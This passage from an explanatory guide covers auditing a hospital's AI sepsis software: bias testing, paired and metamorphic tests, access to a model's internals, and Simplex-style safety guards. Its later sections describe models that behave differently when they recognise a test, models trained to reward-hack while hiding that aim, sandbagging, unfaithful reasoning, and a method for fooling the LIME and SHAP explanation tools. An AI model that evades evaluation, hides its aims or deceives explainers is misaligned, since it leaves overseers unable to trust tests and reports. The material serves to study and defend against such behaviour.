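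Group results are only as good as the outcome the testers measure. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that many American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software gave each patient a risk score. At the academic hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol the rest of the top 45%.

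The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. They then simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

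This happened because the software's makers, who wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, trained it to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Sicker people usually cost more, but American health care spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because of barriers to getting care.

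The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. A tester who checked the software only against the outcome it was built to predict would have found almost no bias. The hospital should therefore ask its vendor what the sepsis software was trained to predict. If the vendor used doctors' treatment decisions as a sign of sepsis, the software may have learned to recognise sepsis late in the same patients as the doctors did.

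The simulation that produced the 46.5% figure used information about how ill people actually turned out to be, which no software has in advance. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own software to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% when they trained it to predict cost. A practical repair might therefore help a great deal but still fall well short of 46.5%. Relying on doctors to correct the scores would help much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation where enrolment depended on the score alone.

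The researchers also had unusually good access, in that they could see what the software was trained to predict. Outside testers can often document a disparity but not explain it.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on the manufacturer's measure. They planned to include the improvements in a later release.

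Other researchers have since used the case to develop better checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, from 2022, tells evaluators to ask whether the predicted outcome is a suitable stand-in for what patients need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, from 2024, examines how the choice of inputs also affects which patients such software identifies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, from 2025, tested a way to find the least biased outcome to predict. The method worked with records from only 1,024 patients, so it could be useful to a single hospital.

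American regulation has moved in the other direction. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that drops "disparate impact" as a way to establish discrimination, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organisation. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. The software in Obermeyer's study did not use race, so its unequal effect was the main evidence against it. Hospitals may now have less legal reason to look for such effects, though they still have medical reasons to do so.

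### Changing one fact about a patient

A paired test compares two inputs that are identical except for one attribute. Researchers have long tested employers this way by sending pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The hospital could copy 1,000 old records, change "interpreter needed" from no to yes in each copy, and run both versions through the software.

Suppose the software gives the same result for both records in 960 pairs, alerts only for the original in 31, and alerts only for the copy in 9. If the change were equally likely to remove an alert or add one, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 9 would happen about once in 1,500 tests. The change therefore appears to make the software less likely to alert. Differences in age or illness cannot explain the result, because both records in a pair describe the same patient. This makes paired tests far more sensitive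 than a comparison of two groups of real patients.

A passed paired test is much weaker evidence. If Obermeyer and colleagues had changed only the race on each patient's record, the scores would have stayed the same, because the software did not use race as an input. It still treated Black patients worse because it used records of what their care had cost. The sepsis software might likewise not use the interpreter field but respond to other data correlated with it. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, a 2026 review, points to laboratory tests as one possibility. If clinicians order tests such as lactate, a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis, less often for some groups, software trained on the results can reflect that difference.

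The hospital can test that explanation by changing the record in a more realistic way. It could take the 888 patients who had no interpreter and whose sepsis the software caught, delete their lactate results, and count how many alerts disappear. If many do, the hospital can then check whether doctors order fewer lactate tests for patients who need an interpreter. If they do, the hospital has found, without seeing the code, a likely cause and something it can fix.

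Testers need to make sure that each altered record still describes a possible patient. Changing the recorded sex of a pregnant patient, for instance, mostly tests how the software handles impossible data.

Even a real difference in output between two paired records may not be unfair. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two versions of a disease risk score, one that uses race and one that doesn't. The study's records underreported family history of disease more often for Black participants, and the version without race underestimated their risk. The version with race was better calibrated, meaning that its predictions were closer to actual outcomes, and it raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. A paired test would have flagged this version even though it served Black participants better. When a paired test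 finds a difference, someone should therefore investigate why the attribute matters and then decide whether the reason is acceptable.

### Tests without an answer sheet

Finding out who really had sepsis takes a doctor's time, and nobody knows the "correct" risk score for a patient at three in the morning. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how the output changes when testers change the input in a known way. If *x* is a record, *T*(*x*) is the changed record and *f* gives the risk score, a test might require that *f*(*T*(*x*)) equals *f*(*x*), or that it is at least as high. For the sepsis software, the rules could include these:

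| Change to the record | What should happen to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Give the temperature in Fahrenheit, correctly labelled, instead of Celsius | No change |
| Move every date forward by one week | No change |
| List two simultaneous blood results in the opposite order | No change |
| Raise the lactate result and leave everything else alone | The same or higher |

A computer can apply all four rules to 20,000 records, making 80,000 checks, without asking a doctor about any patient. The method is particularly good at finding mistakes in how a system handles data, which matter a great deal when a hospital's records are laid out differently from those the software learned from. It is also quick and cheap to repeat, so it is useful after each update.

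Experts need to review the test rules, since a plausible rule may be false. For example, sepsis can cause an abnormally low temperature as well as a fever, so a rise from 35°C to 37°C may well be a good sign. If a tester assumed that a higher temperature should never lower the sepsis risk score, software that passed the test would be medically wrong.

Metamorphic tests also cannot detect an error that is the same before and after the change. Software that gave every patient a score of zero would satisfy all four rules in the table. The hospital therefore still needs some cases with known answers, though it may need fewer to check the basics.

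The hospital can use a small variation of this method to investigate the earlier worry about steroids, which suppress fever. It takes the records of patients with sepsis and a fever whom the software caught, changes their temperature to normal, and counts how many alerts disappear. There is no exact number to expect, but if nine in ten disappear, the software depends heavily on fever, and doctors should not expect it to protect patients on steroids.

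### Asking the same question again

Many systems that use language models can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer shows that a system can get the question right, but not how often it will. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four. Questions within a family differed in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture, but were equally hard.

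The researchers ran 18 models on each question six times. On a single try, the five most consistent models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers used the six runs to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Small gaps between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

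Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model gets each answer right 97.8% of the time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, and its errors are independent, it will give 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time. Astra did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time, and it was almost perfectly consistent on the rest. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

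A tester needs to both repeat questions and vary them. Repeating a question exposes occasional errors, but a model that always gets one version right may always get a slightly different version wrong. In most of the question families that caused trouble for the 12 most consistent models, only one of the four versions did. Kelly and colleagues' variations work much like metamorphic tests, except that the researchers also knew the right answers.

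The percentages would not apply to ordinary work, because the study included only questions that at least one model from an earlier group had got wrong. The study also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score, and nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row.

How many times the hospital should repeat each test depends on its software. If the same record always produces the same score, a few repeats are enough to confirm that. But the vendor may use a language model to read the nurses' notes, and the same record may then produce different scores. If a patient's alert fails to appear one time in ten, a single run will usually miss the problem, while 29 runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

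An occasional failure may also matter less here than a consistent one. The software checks each patient every hour, so it may later catch a case that it missed at first, unless it misses that case every time. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian may hit them before it can check again, so even an occasional failure can be fatal.

### Searching for failures

The tests so far use cases that someone thought to try. But a record with only ten fields and five possible values for each has almost 10 million combinations. If the software fails on one in a million of them, testers who pick at random would need about 3 million attempts to be reasonably sure of finding a failure, by the rule of three.

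An automated search can be much faster because it uses each result to choose the next case. At the hospital, it might go like this:

1. Doctors decide which parts of a record the search may change, and by how much. Blood pressure may vary within a plausible range, for example, but the patient must still clearly have sepsis.
2. The search begins with patients whose sepsis the software caught and makes many slightly altered copies of each record.
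3. It runs the copies and keeps those with the lowest risk scores, since these are the closest to being missed.
4. It alters those copies again and repeats the process until some alerts disappear.
5. Doctors examine the missed cases and look for something they have in common.

A search for failures in a self-driving car's software could run in a simulator, varying a pedestrian's speed, position and clothing and keeping the cases in which the car comes closest to her. A search that also included a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk might have found the weakness in Uber's software before the Tempe crash.

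The search needs some sign that it is getting closer to a failure. If the sepsis software shows only "alert" or "no alert", a patient who barely triggered an alert looks the same as one who triggered it easily, and the search becomes close to guessing. A buyer should therefore ask for the underlying score, which a vendor can usually provide without revealing how the software works.

Search is the best of these tests for finding dangerous situations, but it gives the least reliable estimate of how common they are because it deliberately looks for bad cases. Finding 50 failures in 10,000 attempts therefore does not mean that the software fails on one patient in 200. For the same reason, a supplier cannot apply the rule of three to a search that found nothing.

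The hospital can still use what it finds to estimate how often a weakness would affect patients. If the search shows that alerts often disappear when blood pressure readings arrive late, the IT department can count how many real patients had late readings last year. The hospital can then run those patients' records through the software and see how many it misses. A weakness that affects three patients a decade may call for a warning to staff, but three patients a week is probably reason not to buy the software.

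### When a passed test misleads

All these tests assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that cars from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, the wheels turn on rollers and nobody needs to steer. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

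Repeating the official emissions test, however many times, would not have revealed that the cars polluted more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered this by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise tests, but AI models can learn to do so without anyone intending it, as the earlier example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that one model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of test runs. A model that considers this may still behave as it would outside a test, so the figure does not show how often test results are wrong.

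Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, unexpectedly found that all six models they studied behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. Giving the true purpose had the opposite effect to giving a false one.

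In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while an older model's behavior barely changed. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

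The hospital's sepsis software probably cannot detect that it is being tested, but its vendor can adjust it to suit a test the vendor knows about. If the vendor has seen the hospital's 1,200 sepsis cases, it can tune the software to catch nearly all of them, with little benefit to next year's patients. The hospital should therefore withhold the test records from the vendor and set aside fresh ones for each new version. It should also leave missing results, late entries and misspelled notes as they are, because tidied records are a poor guide to how the software will perform on an ordinary night on the ward.

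## Getting access to what is inside

The hospital's outside tests showed that the software misses sepsis far more often in patients who need an interpreter, but not why. The hospital could learn more from the vendor's records, from the model itself or from the people who built it. It should ask for this access before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

### What to ask for

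| Access | Risks it can reveal | What to put in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Failures on the cases people try | A test copy of the exact version in use, with its underlying scores and enough runs for thorough testing |
| Documentation and training records | A badly chosen target, patients missing from the data, faults the vendor already found | What the software learned to predict, where its data came from, and all internal test results, including bad ones |
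| Logs | Checks the software skipped, changes nobody announced | A record of every input, score, alert and version, with a copy for the hospital |
| Component list | Known flaws in borrowed code, parts shared with other products | A complete list with every update, and prompt warning of any flaw |
| The model's internals | Rare triggers, information the model picks up without anyone intending it | Examination by an independent expert, at the vendor's offices or over a secure connection |
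| The developers | Shortcuts, ignored warnings, decisions nobody wrote down | Private interviews with engineers and testers, and protection for anyone who speaks up |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that access to outputs is the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are evidence of how the actual system behaves. A document may describe a version that the vendor has since replaced. The other five kinds of access therefore add to testing but can't replace it.

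Training records can explain a bad test result. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias they found because they knew that the software predicted cost. At the hospital, the records might show that hardly any of the patients the software learned from had needed an interpreter. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that auditors who know what a developer has already tested can concentrate on what it hasn't. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, want developers to report a system's capabilities, limitations and potential biases. A buyer can copy that requirement into a contract, but should also ask for the test results, because a vendor can easily describe limitations vaguely.

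Logs are usually the easiest of these to get. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that runs another firm's model can typically hold the logs, the instructions given to the model and the record of its actions, but not its training data. But someone has to switch the logging on before anything goes wrong. Overloaded alert software, for example, may silently skip checks. Staff on the ward would see no alerts, just as they would if no patients were at risk, but a log would show a gap where the checks should be.

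A component list, or "software bill of materials", names every library in a product and its version. For AI, it should also name any model that the vendor built on. When researchers find a flaw in a common library, the IT department can look up which of its products contain that library. It can also check whether a backup system shares components with the main one. For example, if the hospital buys a second sepsis alert to catch what the first one misses, but both use the same language model to read nurses' notes, one misreading could stop both from alerting.

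A model's internals include its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and its activations, the values it computes while producing an answer. With access to these, an expert can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. The automated search for missed sepsis cases had to try thousands of altered records to find which changes lowered the score. A tester with gradients can calculate many of those changes directly, which is much faster.

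An expert could also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a patient needs an interpreter. If the probe does no better than chance, the software is probably not treating these patients differently. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A probe that succeeds is weaker evidence that the software does treat them differently, because a model can contain information without using it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, rates probing as low-confidence evidence for this reason.

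Interviews can reveal problems that no design document would mention. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests during certification of the 737 MAX. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. People in that position are unlikely to speak freely in front of a manager.

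Vendors will sometimes refuse access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference from a refusal, as financial auditors do, unless the company has a good reason for it. The hospital's contract could include the same rule. Cost is a more serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit of a company developing the most advanced AI would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit of a sepsis product should cost less, and even at that price, thirty hospitals sharing one audit would pay $10,000 to $20,000 each.

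### How much secrecy is reasonable

Casper and colleagues argue that access to outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can find failures but cannot rule out others. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, for example, these tests don't reveal how the model would behave without it. And when testers find a failure, they learn little about its cause, so the developer may fix only the symptom.

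These are good arguments against relying on outputs alone, but they don't show that examining a model's internals will supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analysed a large model. Their case for access to documents, data and internal test results is stronger, because auditors already know how to read those.

Vendors have real reasons for secrecy. A leak could expose their trade secrets to competitors or give criminals a model to misuse. Training data may include medical records that privacy law protects, and an auditor who works for several companies may pass ideas between them. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google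 had a point about source code, because it reveals little about what a model has learned, but that does not justify withholding training records or test results.

Other industries let inspectors see secrets without taking them away. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies planning a merger give confidential files to a "clean team" that stays out of related business decisions. An AI vendor could let an expert work at its offices under a confidentiality agreement, or run analyses on its servers without copying the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

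Remote access still has technical problems. An auditor who can request enough internal values may reconstruct the model from them. Brundage and colleagues describe a testing system that protects both parties, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small models not in commercial use. A vendor can therefore reasonably refuse to send the hospital a copy of its model, which nobody there could analyse, but would find it harder to justify refusing to let an expert visit.

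AI companies may be becoming more secretive. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that competition is making them less open about their data and designs, although some still publish their models.

### A hidden aim and four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a deliberately hidden problem in a language model. They trained the model to exploit known flaws in the program that scores answers during training, so that it aimed for a high score rather than a good answer. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim.

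*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the teams' success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. That team also lacked access to the model's internals, because it could only send the model questions. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. Still, a buyer who can get only one thing beyond the model's outputs has some reason to choose the training data.

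In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

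Tools that worked on the models' internals did less well. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the hardest ones. The agent often failed to use the evidence it had. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool identified features connected with programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

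These results are compatible with the earlier experiment, because the agent never saw any training data. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that in all such experiments researchers implanted the behaviours with narrow training, and tools that find these may not find problems that arose by themselves.

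Another benchmark, *Pando* (2026), suggests when it is worth looking inside a model. Asking the model worked at least as well as every internal method when it explained itself faithfully, but not when it gave no explanation or a misleading one. An auditor seldom knows in advance which kind of model it has. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, reports that testers in an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute misjudged most of the models even with access to their internals. A hospital that negotiates this access should also budget for someone with the skill and time to use it.

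### Explanations fitted from the outside

A vendor may offer an explanation tool instead of access. When the software flags a patient, the screen might say "mainly because of lactate". Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, produce such explanations without looking inside the model. LIME works roughly like this:

1. It makes many copies of the patient's record, each with small random changes.
2. It runs the copies through the software and records the scores.
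3. It fits a simple formula to those scores, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, in which the copies closest to the real record count most.
4. It presents the facts with the largest weights as the reasons for the result.

In mathematical terms, it looks for the simple formula *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ *π*(*x*′) × [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the software's score for an altered record *x*′, *π*(*x*′) measures how close that record is to the real one, and *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complicated formulas. LIME sets the closeness measure and the penalty by rules of thumb. SHAP replaces some of the patient's facts with typical values from other records and uses game theory to divide the credit for the score among the facts.

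Both tools therefore depend on how the software treats invented patients, and many of those patients look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They wrote programs that made decisions purely on race or gender, using data that included 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and 1,000 loan applicants. They added a detector for altered records, so that the programs discriminated on real records but used an unrelated fact on altered ones. The researchers report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the people they tested.

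Volkswagen's software worked on the same principle. Disguising software this way takes deliberate deceit, so most buyers will never encounter it. It's also easy to catch by other means, because the programs still discriminated against real people, and anyone who split the results by race or gender would have seen it at once. An explanation tool can suggest what to test next, but an explanation that shows no bias is poor evidence that the software is fair.

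For medical images, the explanation is often a map that highlights the parts of the picture that mattered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the weights in parts of an image classifier with random numbers. Some kinds of map looked much the same afterwards, even though the classifier had lost some of what it had learned.

### When a model explains itself

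Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a doctor may find this reasoning more convincing than a list of weights. To test whether it reflects what drove the answer, researchers change something and see what happens.

In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) sums up studies in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. At the hospital, a note saying that a senior doctor doubts the patient has sepsis could act as a hint. The model might follow the doctor's opinion but cite the patient's normal blood pressure to justify its answer.

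In another, they remove the reasoning one sentence at a time. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that sentence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to 16 models and found that most general-purpose models wrote largely "decorative" reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason step by step, did much better. On five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of its sentences were necessary. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, 24% were. An unnecessary sentence can still be true, but a doctor who checks each step may be checking steps that had no effect on the answer. The test costs a dollar or two per model and task, so a buyer could repeat it on its own cases.

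Reasoning can also look responsible even when it departs from the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were instructed to stay faithful to a source even when they were inclined to disagree with it. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o mostly departed from the source without mentioning it, while about 81% of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful. A reader who saw only Claude's reasoning might well approve of it, because the problem is visible only when the reasoning is compared with the original instruction. The hospital's logs should therefore keep the instruction, the source and the reasoning together.

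Written reasoning is still useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an experiment in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught cheating significantly better than one that saw only its actions. Staff should investigate when the reasoning looks wrong, but they can't assume that an answer is right just because the reasoning looks sensible.

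### Choosing a model that people can read

The hospital could avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this should be the normal choice when lives or liberty are at stake. She points out that if an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it could replace the model. So every explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

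Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It is no more accurate than three simple rules based on age and past crimes. It also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. They would notice the omission immediately in a list of three rules. A company can't charge much for three rules, and she thinks this helps explain why courts buy the opaque product.

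Rudin rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the results helped far more, because it helped the team find mistakes in the data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

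That claim is too strong for images and free text. Rudin herself accepts that opaque methods brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can make some of those models more readable without losing accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that readable models seem hard to scale up to the most advanced AI, would probably perform much worse, and may be less readable than they look. Both may be right about different systems. Nobody has written an adequate short list of rules for interpreting a nurse's notes, but a sepsis score based on temperature, pulse and blood results is close to the cases Rudin had in mind.

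The hospital can settle much of this by testing the vendor's software against a simple points score. Suppose the simple score catches 936 of last year's 1,200 sepsis patients and the software catches 960, with the same number of false alarms. The 24 extra patients matter, but nurses who can read the score will see that it relies on fever, which steroids can suppress, and will watch patients on steroids more closely. That could easily make up the difference. If the simple score caught only 720, the hospital would find it hard to justify missing 240 more patients for a readable score. A readable score can also be unfair, but people can see what it uses and argue about it.

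Official guidance generally allows opaque models under certain conditions. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in 2020 by Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, advises organisations to use them only if they have first considered the risks thoroughly and can add tools that explain the results well enough for the setting. The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for riskier uses, including assessment and documentation, but does not ban opaque models as such. Casper and colleagues note that people in the EU harmed by an automated decision may also have a right to an explanation. An organisation that can offer only a LIME chart may struggle to show that its explanation is accurate. The hospital should therefore record which simpler models it tried, how they performed and why it rejected them, since it has no basis for saying it needed the opaque software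 if it never tried a simpler one.

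## Planning for failures that cannot be predicted

Some failures of the hospital's sepsis software will come as a surprise, however much the hospital tests it or the vendor reveals about it. Engineers deal with this by accepting that the software will sometimes fail and limiting the harm when it does.

Bloomfield and Rushby organise this work around four states. A system may be working, it may contain an error that has not yet affected anyone, it may have failed safely, or it may have failed unsafely. A faulty train that comes to a halt has failed safely. Its passengers are late, and the railway takes it out of service for repair. A train that crashes has failed unsafely, and recovery may mean changing the signals along the whole line. Each of the engineers' strategies affects a different change of state:

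| Strategy | What it does | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fault avoidance | Keeps a working system free of errors | The vendor adds more patients who need interpreters to its training data |
| Fault tolerance | Corrects an error before it causes a failure | The software notices that a blood result is missing and requests it again |
| Failure management | Makes sure that a failure is a safe one | Every ward screen shows that the alerts are off, and nurses start extra checks |
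| Resilience | Recovers from an unsafe failure | Doctors treat a patient the software missed, then look for others like her |

Aviation relies mainly on fault avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that with opaque AI, we have to rely more on the other strategies. Resilience suits new technology whose failures are small enough to learn from, but it is no use against a failure that must never happen.

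### How much to trust the opaque part

Bloomfield and Rushby want the safety of the whole system to depend as little as possible on the AI. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, which holds that careful training, built-in safeguards and automated examination can make the AI itself safe enough. In their 2025 paper, they complain that AI companies' safety plans mostly rely on adjusting the model, an approach they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

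Better training prevents some failures, which leaves fewer for a guard to catch. But when the tolerable failure rate is very low, it is hard to show how far the training can be trusted. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for the machinery that runs services such as power and water.

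But guards need accurate information about their surroundings. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is easy to guard, because ordinary navigation equipment can detect when it is about to leave. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard needs to locate pedestrians, which is one of the tasks engineers gave to AI. If the guard relies on the car's own perception system, and that system misses a pedestrian, the guard will not stop the car from driving into them.

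A carmaker can give the guard simpler sensors, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking, but these protect against only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with sideways collisions at intersections. A simple system may also brake abruptly when there is no danger.

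Nuclear plants reduce this problem by adding a middle layer. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes if conditions approach a limit, and a third shuts the plant down. Safety depends on the third, but the second makes disruptive shutdowns rarer. In a car, the middle layer could be a second AI that keeps well away from cyclists and cardboard boxes alike, without trying to tell them apart. Another option is to make the AI's job easier, for example by running a driverless bus on its own fenced track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

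A hospital is in a better position than a carmaker because a thermometer and a blood pressure cuff can measure a patient's condition without AI.

### A guard and its backup, step by step

A common design for guards is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to try out new controllers safely on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple safety controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so it doesn't have to do the capable controller's job.

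Suppose the hospital buys a self-driving cart to deliver medicines. Learned software steers it, and the backup can do nothing except brake. The guard might work like this:

1. *It measures.* A laser scanner gives the distance to the nearest object ahead, and a wheel sensor gives the cart's speed. The learned software uses neither of them.
2. *It predicts.* Ten times a second, the guard calculates how far the cart would travel if the backup took over at the next check.
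3. *It intervenes.* If the nearest object is closer than that distance, the guard disconnects the learned software and the backup brakes.
4. *It returns control.* Once the way has been clear for several seconds, the learned software may drive again.

If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* the braking rate, the distance in step 2 is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 1.5 metres per second, with a 0.3-second delay and braking at 1 metre per second squared, *d* is about 1.6 metres. The guard has to act while the backup can still succeed, so it can't wait until a collision is imminent.

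The formula also assumes that the object is standing still. The cart takes 1.8 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers another 2.5 metres in that time. The guard would have to act at about 4.1 metres, and in a busy corridor the cart would hardly move. If the hospital limits the cart to 0.5 metres per second, 1.4 metres is enough. A slower machine is often easier to guard, so a lower speed limit is worth considering before paying for a more sophisticated guard.

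Designers have studied the return of control from the backup to the main controller less than any other step. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design the backup keeps control forever. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which the main controller resumes when the system is safe and stable. But software that has just driven towards a wall may do it again, and if the same distance triggers both changes, control may switch rapidly back and forth. The guard should therefore return control only when the wall is farther away than the distance that triggers a takeover, and it should call a technician after several interventions in an hour.

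Phan and colleagues, who applied their design to an artificial pancreas, also use the interventions to retrain the main controller. Retraining may well make interventions rarer, but like any other update it requires new testing.

The backup doesn't always have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related idea, in which the system can always return to the last path it calculated to be safe.

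The sepsis software only gives advice, so it needs a different safeguard. Its most dangerous failure is not raising an alert when a patient has sepsis. The hospital could use a simple rule based on the pulse, temperature, breathing and blood pressure that nurses measure themselves. If enough of these are abnormal, the nurse calls a doctor, whatever the software shows. The software can only add alerts. If it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than before the hospital bought it, as long as nurses keep taking the measurements.

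### When the guard fails too

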